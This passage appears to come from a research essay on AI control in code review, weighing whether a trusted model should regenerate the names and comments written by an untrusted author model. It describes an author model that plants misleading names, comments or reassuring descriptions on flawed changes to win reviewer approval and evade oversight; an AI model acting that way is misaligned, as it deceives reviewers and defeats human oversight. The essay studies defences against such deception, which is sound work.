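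The function's own name had the most influence on summaries. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, the average score was 16.8 for function names, 18.5 for parameter names and 19.0 for local variable names. This complicates regeneration, which often has to leave function names unchanged. But the tool can hide the name from the trusted model, because nobody runs the copy that the model reads. The model would see `f0` instead of `refresh_valid_sessions`, and the real file would keep the original name.

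Prompting models to cope with misleading names was less effective than hiding the names. Shen and colleagues tried showing models examples of renamed code. They also tried warning models that names might have changed and telling them to substitute neutral names before answering. These measures improved some summaries of code with misleading names, but for two of the models, even the best result scored lower than when a program had already replaced the names with placeholders.

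The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may depend less on names. The results remain relevant because a team may choose an older model as its trusted model.

### When a model understands the code but keeps the wrong name

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 repeats misleading names when it turns obfuscated code back into readable code. The main test program was a JavaScript simulation in which points on a screen push each other apart. Some of its names meant the opposite of what the code did. For example, the strength of the pushing force was called `attraction`, and the setting that slows the points down was called `amplification`.

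How often the wrong names survived depended on how the request described the task:

| Request | Runs that kept `attraction` | Runs that kept `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the code | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In another 12 runs, Guzmán Lorenzo used four versions of the request to restore the code, and the model kept both wrong names every time. Guzmán Lorenzo told the model to check the names in nine of those runs, and warned in three of the nine that the names might be deliberately misleading. The model took longer when told to check, about 53 seconds compared with 37. In five runs on a second program, which finds the shortest path between two points, fresh implementations contained none of the wrong names.

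In 15 of the 17 runs that kept a wrong name in the simulation, the model also described the operation correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of these cases. For example, it could write a variable called `attraction` next to a comment about the strength of repulsion. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model treats restoring code as a kind of translation and so preserves the names it finds, but says the experiments can't establish the cause.

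People also repeat words they have just seen. One of Feitelson and colleagues' scenarios described a credit card that gives customers benefits. Almost everyone who read it in English used "benefit" in their names, while people who read it in Hebrew and then chose English names also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". Those who read it in English had no reason to avoid "benefit", just as a trusted model has no reason to avoid a word like "safe" unless it detects that the word is wrong.

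Informed regeneration most resembles the request to rewrite the code with correct names. In those runs the model always introduced the right names but often left the wrong ones elsewhere. A name map would prevent that mixture by giving each declaration a single new name, but the model could still choose a bad one. A program could reject any new name that shares a word with the old one. That would stop `safe_margin` from becoming `safe_interval`, but it would not stop it from becoming `security_buffer`, and it would also reject good names that reuse an accurate word.

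In another way, the proposal is closer to the tests on readable code, because the trusted model would receive ordinary source code rather than obfuscated code. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected the wrong names in both programs that contained them, and false comments in another program did not affect its analysis. However, Guzmán Lorenzo ran each test only once.

A small follow-up on readable code was less encouraging. Fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 received code with wrong names and correct comments and had to check each name. Each model flagged wrong names in two of three runs, but neither removed every wrong name from the code in any run. The evidence on readable code therefore conflicts, and it comes from fewer than ten runs.

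The case study as a whole is also limited. One person designed the programs, ran the experiments and scored the results. It covered two programs, and 183 of the 192 repeated runs used the same model. A program counted the surviving names, and another model's count matched in 17 of 20 responses. In the other three, the program had missed a wrong name, so it may have counted too few. The figure of 15 out of 17 is less secure, because Guzmán Lorenzo scored those runs by hand knowing which names were wrong. Only nine runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the study provides little evidence about whether a weaker model would repeat wrong names more often.

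### Why a fresh implementation is not a substitute

If fresh implementations contain fewer wrong names, a team might be tempted to have the trusted model rewrite the session function and show the reviewer the result. The model would probably write something like this:

```python
def refresh_valid_sessions(sessions, now):
    """Return the sessions that have not expired."""
    return [s for s in sessions if s.expiry > now]
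```

The docstring is true of the fresh implementation, and a reviewer would be right to approve that code. But the author model's function, which allows the extra five minutes, would run instead. The fresh implementation would have hidden those five minutes from the reviewer, who needed to question them.

The team could merge the fresh implementation instead, but then the weaker model would be writing the code, which the proposal is meant to avoid. Guzmán Lorenzo checked whether the fresh implementations kept the main steps of each algorithm, and they did in all ten runs. Keeping the main steps isn't enough for code review, since the version above has the same main step as the author model's function and still behaves differently.

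A team can borrow the framing without using the code by asking the trusted model to document the function as if nobody had documented it before, rather than to correct existing documentation. In blind regeneration, this is the only possible task because the model has no earlier documentation to correct.

### Informed and blind regeneration compared

| | Informed regeneration | Blind regeneration |
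|---|---|---|
| Understanding, if the original text is accurate | Better, because names and comments explain the purpose | Worse, with more risk of vague or mistaken names |
| Understanding, if the original text is misleading | The text can draw the model towards a wrong description | The hidden text has no effect |
| Repetition | Possible even when the model understands the code | The model can't copy hidden text, but may reach the same wrong description by itself |
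| Author-only information | The model can pass it on but can't check it | The model never sees it |

If every mistake mattered equally, whether to hide the original names would depend on how often they were misleading. In the matching test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 8.5 points lower with placeholders than with good names, and 20.4 points lower with misleading names. By a rough calculation, hiding the names would improve its average accuracy only if more than about 42% (8.5 / 20.4) of the code had misleading names. The threshold is about 30% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 27% for Llama 3. Most teams would expect misleading names to be rarer than that, so informed regeneration looks better on average accuracy alone.

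But some mistakes matter more than others. Blind regeneration will more often produce a vague name such as `offset`, which slows the reviewer down, while informed regeneration will more often repeat a false reassurance, which could lead the reviewer to approve a flawed change. Average accuracy is also a reliable guide only if misleading names turn up at random, and an author model that works against its users can save them for the few changes where they do the most damage. A team that worries mainly about deliberate deception is therefore safer with blind regeneration, despite its lower average accuracy.

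In blind regeneration, the trusted model still sees some of what the author model wrote: numbers, library calls, names that the tool has to keep, and string literals. For example, the session function's log message, "removed all expired sessions", would give the trusted model the same false description as the docstring.

The tool could also hide such messages from the trusted model. When Queyrut and colleagues hid the text strings in 100 methods, the similarity between the models' names and the originals barely changed, going from 47.3% to 46.9% for Qwen and from 45.2% to 45.4% for OLMo. If the logic depends on a string, such as a field name that the program looks up as text, the tool would have to leave the string visible or replace it with a unique placeholder.

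The code's structure can't be hidden from the trusted model, which has to describe it. In the same experiment, rewriting the order and conditions of the code's steps lowered the similarity more than hiding the strings did, to 44.7% for Qwen and 43.4% for OLMo. The way an author model structures its code can therefore make the code harder to describe well, even if the trusted model receives none of the documentation.

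Familiar code carries the opposite risk. The session function looks much like a routine filter for expired items, so a weak model might recognise the pattern, overlook the addition and write "Return the sessions that have not expired" without having seen the original docstring. A reviewer who compared the two docstrings would find that they agree, and could mistake that for independent confirmation. An ordinary program could catch this particular mistake by checking that the new docstring mentions every number in the function, or at least by flagging that 300 is missing.

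A tool can also combine blind and informed regeneration. The trusted model would write the names and comments blind, and the tool would lock them. In a separate request, the model would compare the author model's text with the code and list any disagreements for the reviewer. This would suit the models in Guzmán Lorenzo's small follow-up, both of which were better at pointing out wrong names than at removing them. None of these studies tried the combination. The author model's text could still mislead the trusted model into missing a disagreement, but it could no longer affect the names and comments that the reviewer reads.

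## What is lost when the author's own explanation is withheld

Blind regeneration keeps the author model's wording away from the trusted model and the reviewer, but it also discards any information the author model had that the code doesn't show. Even informed regeneration can lose this information, because the trusted model may drop a remark it can't check.

### What only the author knows

Author-only information is the reasons, requirements and outside facts that nobody can work out from the code alone. Suppose the author model had a good reason for the five-minute allowance in the session function. It might have known any of these things:

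| Kind of information | Example | Can the trusted model get it from the code? | From the task description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a choice | The allowance stops servers with fast clocks from ending logins early | No, it can only guess | Only if the task mentions the clocks |
| Requirement | A login must never end before its stated time | No | Usually |
| Rejected alternative | A one-minute allowance still logged some users out | No | Almost never |
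| Fact about another system | The servers' clocks differ by up to three minutes | Not from this function | Sometimes |
| Unit | `expiry` is in seconds | Often, from the code that sets it | Rarely |
| Condition for callers | `now` and `expiry` must use the same time zone | Partly | Rarely |

Units are the easiest of these to recover, if the trusted model can see the relevant code. The regenerated name `grace_seconds` is correct only if session times are in seconds, which the function doesn't establish. If they were in milliseconds, the allowance would last less than a third of a second, and the new name would make it look a thousand times longer. The trusted model could determine the unit from the code that sets `expiry`, so the pipeline should include that code.

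Conditions that callers must meet are harder to infer from the code. The trusted model can infer that every session needs an `expiry` field, because the function would crash without it. But a time zone mistake would make the function keep or drop the wrong sessions without crashing, and its code contains no warning for callers about that.

Rejected alternatives are usually lost for good. The author model tries them after it receives the task, and the finished code contains only the option it kept. For example, if the model tried a one-minute allowance and found it too short, a maintainer who doesn't know this may shorten the current allowance and bring the old problem back.

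The trusted model might guess correctly that the code is allowing for clock differences, since such allowances are common. But a reviewer couldn't distinguish a guess from a known reason, so the team should have the trusted model describe only what the code does, not why.

### When a wrong comment is useful

Suppose an online shop has this rule in its code:

```python
# Orders of 100 or more ship free.
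free_shipping = total > 100
```

The comment and the code disagree about an order of exactly 100. A reviewer who notices this has found either a bug or a careless comment, and can ask which. A trusted model that saw only the code would write:

```python
# Orders over 100 ship free.
free_shipping = total > 100
```

The comment is now accurate, but the possible bug is much harder to see. The central difficulty with regeneration is that a comment derived from the code will match the code whether or not the code does what the shop wanted.

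The session function seems to be a counterexample, because an accurate docstring made its extra five minutes easier to notice. But most programmers already expect an expired login to stop working, so they will question an accurate description of one that doesn't. They can't know from general experience whether a particular shop's free shipping starts at 100 or just above it. Regeneration therefore loses the most useful information where correct behaviour depends on a local rule, such as a price threshold or a legal deadline.

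A contradiction between comment and code helps only if someone compares the two, and many readers don't. It also mainly reveals honest mistakes, because an author model trying to hide the shipping bug could write "Orders over 100 ship free" itself.

A contradiction between documentation and code also doesn't show which one is wrong. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a widely used Java library. The documentation said that the method `startsWithAny`, which checks how a piece of text begins, ignored the difference between capital and small letters, but the code did not. The developers decided that the code was right and fixed the documentation by changing one word.

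### Tests that make a bug look intended

No one has directly measured how often regenerated comments conceal bugs, but researchers have studied a similar problem with tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) introduced small faults, such as a changed comparison or constant, into 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. It saw the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct merged code.

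Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others either passed on both versions or failed on both. In one case from SciPy, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

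A trusted model given the same faulty code might write "Raises an error by default", which would be accurate but just as unhelpful. The percentages don't carry over to comments, though, partly because the procedure favoured tests that agreed with the code. The model had up to six turns to make each test pass on the faulty version. The tests that revealed faults were those it never got to pass, and ordinary test-writing tools would have discarded them.

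Those leftover tests suggest that a model can sometimes predict the right behaviour even when it is given the wrong code. A team could therefore give the trusted model a separate place to report anything unexpected, so that these reports don't have to fit into an accurate docstring.

The model's expectations are not very dependable, though. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) tested whether a language model could judge if assertions about a method were correct, and found that it was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code was buggy. In one explanation, the model rejected an assertion because the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

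Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests and found that between 83% and 91% still accepted their fault at the end of the study period. If someone fixes the fault, such a test fails, and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. A merged comment that accurately describes a bug can't fail like a test, but it could also lead the next maintainer to think the bug is intended.

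### How much reviewers value explanations

Developers say they value explanations, but there is little evidence that explanations change the outcome of a review. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) surveyed developers for *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, and 60% of the 57 who gave valid responses considered pull request descriptions very or extremely important. Respondents most consistently valued the purpose of a change, the reason for it and links to related issues. They valued descriptions for understanding the change under review and as a record for later.

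Before running the survey, the researchers analysed about 80,000 GitHub pull requests from 156 projects. They looked for links between the content of a description and what happened next, such as how long the review took and whether the project merged the change. Most of the links were negligible. Two were larger:

- The odds of a merge were about 12% to 20% higher when the description explained the code changes.
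- They were 64% to 72% higher when the author stated what kind of feedback they wanted.

These are correlations, and people who write careful descriptions may also write better code. The data also ends in 2019, before coding agents existed. The main limitation for regeneration is that a merge doesn't show that the reviewers made the correct decision. Pirouzkhah and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers missed, so their results can't show whether hiding a description would make reviewers catch fewer of them.

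They also had to leave out the reason for a change, the part that regeneration is least able to replace. They used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to identify what each description contained, and checked its answers on 100 descriptions. When it labeled a description as giving a reason, it was right only 30% of the time, compared with an average of 85% across all the parts. A newer model would probably do better, but a team that wants its trusted model to extract the author's reasons and pass them on should test it first.

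### Code that arrives without a reason

Reviewers of AI-written code often complain that they can't find out why it was written that way. To study such complaints, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, and used language models to label the themes in a sample of 3,100. They used these labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect review. One of the theory's 26 factors is "code opacity", which is the loss of the reasons behind a design when no human author formed the intent.

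According to the theory, opacity affects reviewers in three ways:

- It slows them down, because they have to work out what the code was supposed to achieve. One practitioner wrote that "you're reconstructing intent".
- It makes them less effective even when they try hard, because they have no standard to judge the code against.
- It lowers their motivation. Another practitioner called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

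The theory also predicts that if nobody knows why the code is structured as it is, the team will later find it harder to debug, extend and review. Practitioners call this problem comprehension debt.

This evidence shows what practitioners believe but does not measure review itself. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as untested and warn that their sources include enthusiastic early adopters, companies with products to sell, and possibly some AI-written text.

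If the complaints are accurate, they are a weaker argument against regeneration than they first seem. These reviewers were mostly reading AI-written code with its original comments and descriptions, and they still couldn't find the intent. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier research in which commit messages on AI-written code tended to describe the change but not the reason for it. Replacing that kind of text with another description loses little. A team would still lose the occasional comment that records something the agent learned while working, such as that a shorter allowance had failed.

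Some of the practitioners also support the concern behind regeneration, writing that polished AI code makes reviewers less wary. Regenerated code would be polished too, however.

### The Rust project's answer

The developers of the Rust programming language address the same worry in almost the opposite way. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, describes rules that five Rust teams adopted for the repository containing the compiler. Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, a language model may write some of the code, but people must write the explanation, including documentation comments, pull request descriptions, the compiler's error messages and safety comments.

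A safety comment shows why a description of the code isn't always enough. Rust normally prevents programs from misusing memory, but programmers can mark a piece of code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it themselves. By convention, they add a comment explaining why it is safe:

```rust
// SAFETY: the check above ensures that i < items.len().
let item = unsafe { items.get_unchecked(i) };
```

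A trusted model that only described this line might write "Gets item `i` without checking that it exists". That would be accurate, but the reviewer would lose an argument they could check. In this example, the trusted model could recover the argument by reading the earlier check, but it couldn't if the guarantee came from another program or from a rule that callers have to follow.

Nelson explains that a polished, well-tested pull request used to be a sign that someone had put effort into a change and understood it. It no longer is. Most of a reviewer's work, in Nelson's view, consists of decisions about whether a change is a good idea and whether its approach is right, and code can't answer those questions. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, a guide for contributors, suggests questions that authors should ask themselves before submitting:

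- Why is this the right fix, and what other fixes are possible?
- Which conditions did the existing code rely on, and does the change preserve them?
- What are you still not certain about?

These questions cover much of the information that regeneration loses because only the author has it, but here a person has to supply it and answer for it. Under the policy, contributors can't blame a language model for their contributions. If the description is wrong, the reviewer can ask its author to explain, and the Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* advises reviewers to do this in borderline cases. It also lists a pull request description that doesn't match the code as an obvious sign of undisclosed AI use, so a contradiction can be evidence about the author as well as the code.

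Accountability doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. The person who asked for the change knows what it was for, but may not know why the author model chose 300 seconds. They are allowed to ask the model, and could then reword its answer without checking it. By the policy's own account, many of its clauses are unenforceable. It also doesn't cover most names, so a reviewer could still see a name like `safe_margin` in code that a model was allowed to write.

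The rules also have drawbacks. Contributors have to find a willing reviewer before they open a pull request with AI-written code. If such changes make up more than half of those merged in a six-week window, the project stops accepting new ones for at least ten days. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a discussion on a Rust forum, a programmer with injured wrists worried about the limits on AI autocompletion, which reduces typing. Another contributor, who said they had made more than 100 pull requests, objected that the policy treats AI-assisted work as inferior by default.

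The approach would also be hard to copy in a company whose agents open pull requests all day, because people there may not have time to understand and explain each one. According to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*, LLVM, another compiler project, lets contributors submit AI-written text if they have read and reviewed it, can answer questions about it and accept full responsibility. This is less work for contributors than writing the explanation themselves, but the reviewer still sees the author model's wording.

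A project with Rust's policy couldn't merge regenerated documentation comments, since a model would have written them. But the policy allows any use of a language model if only one person sees the output, so a Rust reviewer could regenerate comments on their own screen without changing the file.

### Ways to keep the information

A team that uses regeneration can keep some of what the author model knew, but several of the methods also let its wording back in:

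| Method | What it keeps | How much of the author's wording reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the trusted model the task description | The requirement, and any facts in the task | None, if a person wrote the task |
| Delay the author's text | Everything the author model wrote | All of it, after the reviewer's first judgement |
| List disagreements | Claims that conflict with the code | The conflicting claims, quoted or paraphrased |
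| Turn claims into tests | Claims about what the code does | None, if the tests have neutral names |

The task description is the best source for requirements because it existed before the code, so a bug in the code can't have influenced it. If the shop's manager wrote "free shipping from 100", the trusted model can point out that the code excludes an order of exactly 100. But many tasks are vague, and "clean up expired sessions" doesn't settle whether an allowance is acceptable. The trusted model may also describe what the task asked for instead of what the code does. To prevent this, the tool can have it describe the code first and compare the description with the task in a separate request. The team should also check who wrote the task, because if the author model drafted or expanded it, the trusted model will be shown the author model's wording again.

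Of these methods, only delaying the author's text keeps everything. The reviewer reads the regenerated version, records any objections, and then opens the original. In the session example, they would first question the five minutes and then find the comment about clocks. They may then drop a correct objection because the author's explanation sounds reasonable. Requiring reviewers to check the author's reason before withdrawing an objection would help, but it would slow reviews.

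A list of disagreements between the author's text and the code shows the reviewer less of that text, and warns that the parts it shows conflict with the code. But models can be poor at making such lists. Kiecker and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on 71 Java methods whose documentation was wrong and 71 whose documentation the developers had corrected. They asked it whether the code and documentation agreed, using four prompts that varied the wording and the amount of surrounding code. When it reported a disagreement, it was right 53% to 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. In a more realistic collection, where only a tenth of the methods had wrong documentation, this fell to between 10% and 20%, so most reports would be false alarms and a reviewer would soon stop reading them.

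How the team asks the model may matter. *DocPrism* (2025) has a model find where code and documentation conflict and explain why, instead of just answering yes or no. This would suit regeneration better because the reviewer could check each explanation against the relevant line.

Turning claims into tests avoids relying only on the model's opinion. In *CASCADE*, a model reads the documentation, lists the behaviour it describes and writes a test for each item. For the shipping rule, one test would check that an order of exactly 100 ships free, and it would fail on the code above. The model may have misunderstood the documentation, so it also writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone. The tool reports a disagreement only if at least one test fails on the original code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse. Nobody merges the new version, so it doesn't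 matter that a weaker model wrote it.

When this tool reported a disagreement in the set of 142 methods, it was right 88% of the time. In the more realistic collection it was right 39% of the time, about twice as often as the best direct question. But it found only 21% of the real disagreements, because Kiecker and colleagues designed it to avoid false alarms even if it missed some errors. A team could use it to find some contradictions before regeneration hides them, but if it reported none, the team couldn't treat that as evidence that none existed. The tests must also come from the author's text, not the code, or they could enforce the bug, as the tests did in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues.

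Tests and a list of disagreements would both lose the reason for the clock allowance, because "The servers' clocks disagree" doesn't conflict with the code and no test of the function can confirm it. The trusted model could instead turn the remark into a question for the people who run the servers, asking whether the clocks ever differ by several minutes. The reviewer would still see the author model's claim, but without its reassuring wording, and the answer would come from someone who can check. If the clocks agreed to within a second, the reviewer would have a reason to question both the allowance and the comment justifying it.

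## Whether the protection is worth the loss of understanding

Regeneration takes information away from the reviewer on every change, but it protects them only on the changes where the author model's wording would have misled them. The argument that this is a good trade has five premises:

1. Reviewers' decisions depend partly on names and comments.
2. The author model may use names and comments to win approval, because it intends to or because its training rewarded approval.
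3. Regeneration removes most of that influence.
4. The extra flaws that reviewers catch outweigh the ones they miss because they understand the code less well.
5. No cheaper measure does as well.

A team needs all five to justify the procedure. The evidence for them is uneven, and whether the last two hold depends on the change.

### Whether wording affects reviewers' decisions

Experiments on naming and AI code adoption show that wording affects how quickly people understand code and how much of it they use. Merge records give the best reason to doubt that wording has much effect in practice. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow code, including 111 by GitHub Copilot that projects merged or rejected without anyone commenting. The merged and rejected fixes did not differ in size or in the length, headings or claims of their descriptions. But the merged ones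 came from projects that accepted a larger share of agent pull requests in general (77% against 45%) and had already merged more Copilot pull requests (13 against 1.5).

A project that decides by track record won't change its decision because a docstring changed. Some projects barely read the code, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the review of AI-generated pull requests. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) cites a finding that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

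But *Merged, Not Measured* compared the descriptions' length and claims, which doesn't show whether the claims were true. Nor does a merge show that the reviewer was right. A developer who wants to avoid reading the logic may also rely more on the docstring. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests with more structured descriptions, but those changes may have been easier.

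There is good evidence that the wording of comments and identifiers affects how quickly people read code and how willing they are to use it. The evidence that wording affects whether they catch a flaw is much weaker, and regeneration can't help where nobody reads the code.

### Whether the author model exploits it

One fair objection is that none of the studies described so far found a model writing comments to get flawed code approved. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks, the misleading part was the code's logic. Obvious mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code are also rare.

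However, the premise doesn't require a scheming model. The same researchers found that ordinary training for approval made a model's arguments more convincing when they were wrong. Even without this effect, agents' usual prose may be misleading enough to support the premise. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), practitioners who helped design new review workflows complained that agents sound very sure of their solutions and present every part of a change as equally certain, yet may reverse their position completely if challenged.

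Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an automatic check may learn a style that makes later review harder. They also watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, and had found none at the time.

Overconfident wording is probably already common. There is also a plausible risk that models learn to write certain comments because they win approval, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

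### Whether regeneration removes it

Regeneration leaves in place much of what influences a reviewer, including public function names, the complexity of the code, and any log messages that the tool doesn't mask. With informed regeneration, the trusted model may also repeat the author model's wording.

This objection applies less to blind regeneration, because a team can list all of the author model's wording that still reaches the reviewer. For the session function, the list would contain `refresh_valid_sessions` and the log message, and the review tool could mask both. If the team also hides the pull request description, the reviewer sees almost none of the author model's wording.

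Removing most of the original wording might still leave much of its influence on the reviewer. A regenerated docstring can make a flawed change look tidy and well understood, which may be part of what the original docstring did. So the premise holds for wording if the team uses blind regeneration, but is unproven for influence.

### When the gain exceeds the loss

To compare the gain with the loss, we can consider only the flawed changes and define four quantities:

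- *q* is the probability that the author model's text works against the reviewer.
- *g* is the gain in catch rate from regeneration when it does.
- *c* is the loss in catch rate from regeneration when it doesn't.
- *L* is how many times more a missed flaw costs in the first case than in the second.

If flaws are equally common in both cases, a team should regenerate when

*q* × *g* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

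which is the same as

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *g* × *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that regeneration raises the catch rate by 15 percentage points when the text is harmful (*g* = 0.15) and lowers it by 10 points otherwise (*c* = 0.10). If every missed flaw is equally serious (*L* = 1), the threshold for *q*, the share of flawed changes with harmful text, is 40%. At that threshold, 400 out of 1,000 flawed changes would have harmful text. Reviewers would catch 60 more of those and miss 60 more of the other 600, so the total caught would stay the same.

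If a missed flaw does ten times as much damage when the text is harmful, the threshold falls to 6.25%. The difference could be that large because a flaw a model has deliberately disguised is likely to be more damaging than an ordinary mistake.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit / harm). Substituting *g* × *L* for the benefit and *c* for the harm gives the threshold for regeneration. Just as a dangerous disease can justify treating many people who don't have it, seriously damaging sabotage can justify regenerating many honest comments.

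#### When flaws are not equally common

A model working against its users would put its misleading text on flawed changes, because sound ones don't need it. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the share of changes with harmful text that are flawed, and *f*<sub>0</sub> the share of other changes that are flawed. If *q* now refers to all changes, the condition becomes

*q* × *f*<sub>1</sub> × *g* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *f*<sub>0</sub> × *c*

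With the same illustrative values for *g* and *c*, the thresholds are:

| Flaws in changes with harmful text | Threshold for *q* if *L* = 1 | Threshold for *q* if *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as common as in other changes | 57% | 11.8% |
| Equally common | 40% | 6.25% |
| Four times as common | 14% | 1.6% |

Flaws could be half as common if, say, a model boasted mostly about trivial changes that were hard to get wrong.

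#### What the real numbers might be

The only rough guide to *q* is the count of mismatched pull request descriptions by Gong and colleagues. The overall rate was 1.7%, but it ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. If those rates were *q*, and if flaws were equally common in both cases, regeneration would pay off only for these values of *L*:

| Value of *q* | Smallest *L* that justifies regeneration |
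|---|---|
| 0.4% (Devin) | about 166 |
| 1.7% (all five agents) | about 39 |
| 8.7% (GitHub Copilot) | about 7 |

These rates are a poor substitute for *q*, because they cover only obvious mismatches in descriptions, which may put a reviewer on guard.

No experiment has measured *g* or *c* for regeneration, and nobody has compared how common flaws are in changes with and without misleading text. Each team has to judge *L* for its own software. Teams therefore can't use the formula to decide what to do, but they can use it to find where they disagree. Someone who expects sabotage and someone who has never seen any will choose very different values of *q*, and better evidence about reading comprehension won't resolve that difference.

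The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and the sound changes that reviewers reject. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are flawed, *q* is 10% and *L* is 10. Regeneration would then catch the equivalent of 7.5 more ordinary flaws and miss 4.5 more, for a net gain of three. If it added one minute to each review, reviewers would spend about 17 more hours to get that gain. A bank might find that worthwhile, while a small company might prefer to spend the time on tests.

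On these numbers, the fourth premise fails for ordinary changes from a model that nobody has particular reason to suspect, but it holds when there is strong reason to suspect the model or when a disguised flaw would do serious harm.

### Cheaper measures

Regeneration has several rivals, and a team can combine most of them:

| Measure | Protection from misleading wording | Reviewer's understanding | Cost | New errors |
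|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind regeneration | Strong for most names and comments | Somewhat lower, and the author's reasons are lost | A model run, renaming checks and a stored name map | Vague or false names and comments |
| Deleting comments | Removes comments but leaves names | Little lost in short functions, but outside facts disappear | Almost none | None if comments with effects stay |
| Neutral names and no comments | Strongest | Much lower in long or difficult code | Low, apart from the reviewer's time | Only bugs in the renaming tool |
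| Showing both texts | Partial, and probably better if the author's text comes last | Highest | A model run and more reading | The trusted model's mistakes, which the reviewer can compare with the original |
| Tests | None, but they can catch a flaw whatever the comments claim | Unchanged | Writing and running them | Tests that enforce a bug |
| Trusted model as second reviewer | Indirect, because the reviewer still reads the author's text | Unchanged | A model run and time to check its findings | False alarms and false reassurance |

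For short functions, deleting comments is probably the strongest alternative to regeneration. An experienced reviewer loses little, and no model can introduce a new false statement. But deletion would leave the name `safe_margin` in the session function, and *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) identifies names as a major factor in misleading code.

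Deleting comments can also hide an honest warning. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) tested whether models could find planted vulnerabilities in software that moves assets between blockchains. Their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 24% to 60% when they could see the code's original comments. Most of the improvement came in scenarios where the comments revealed the missing check, and one scenario showed no improvement. The comments may not have helped the models analyse the code, but a reviewer who never saw them would have missed the clue.

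Showing reviewers both texts may require little change in their habits. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of the 996 people who answered questions about how they used AI in reviews used it to understand pull requests and guide their reading, so they already have a second account of the code. The team would need to make sure that this account comes from the trusted model and doesn't paraphrase the author model's description.

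The team can also show the reviewer the task a person gave the author model, which takes almost no extra work and can be combined with any of these measures. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) observed 32 practitioners reviewing Python files in which some passages were labeled with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Fourteen used the prompt in their review. Seven treated it as documentation, five as a requirement to check the code against, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, a comparison that a regenerated docstring alone doesn't allow.

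Reviewers want this information. Newman and colleagues asked developers which of 14 changes to their organisation or workflow had helped most with the burden of review. More context about the author's intent came second, with 26% placing it among their top two, just behind having authors review their own changes before submitting them, at 27%.

The fifth premise is not supported as a general claim. For many changes, the task description, good tests and perhaps deleting the comments should provide most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Regeneration has an advantage when the code is too long to read with neutral names and its original names may mislead.

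### The trusted model as a second reviewer

Instead of rewriting comments and identifiers, the trusted model could report flaws it finds in the code. The human reviewer would keep the original comments and names, and the team wouldn't have to rename anything. But a weaker trusted model may judge code poorly.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models a description of a task and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models couldn't run any tests. HumanEval contains short Python tasks, and QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects. When the models had to answer only yes or no, three of them made these errors:

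| Model | HumanEval: accepted buggy code | HumanEval: rejected correct code | QuixBugs: accepted buggy code | QuixBugs: rejected correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 27.5% | 52.5% |

Half of these programs were buggy, but false alarms become a bigger problem when flaws are rare. If 50 of 1,000 changes were flawed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made errors at its HumanEval rates, it would object to about 49 flawed changes and 249 sound ones, so only about one objection in six would be right.

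Asking GPT-4o to also explain its answer and propose a fix didn't solve this. Its wrong rejections on a third set of problems rose from 184 to 451, while its wrong acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. In nearly half of their wrong rejections, the models reported a logic error that didn't exist. In another 14%, they invented a requirement. A reviewer would have to check each of these claims before dismissing it.

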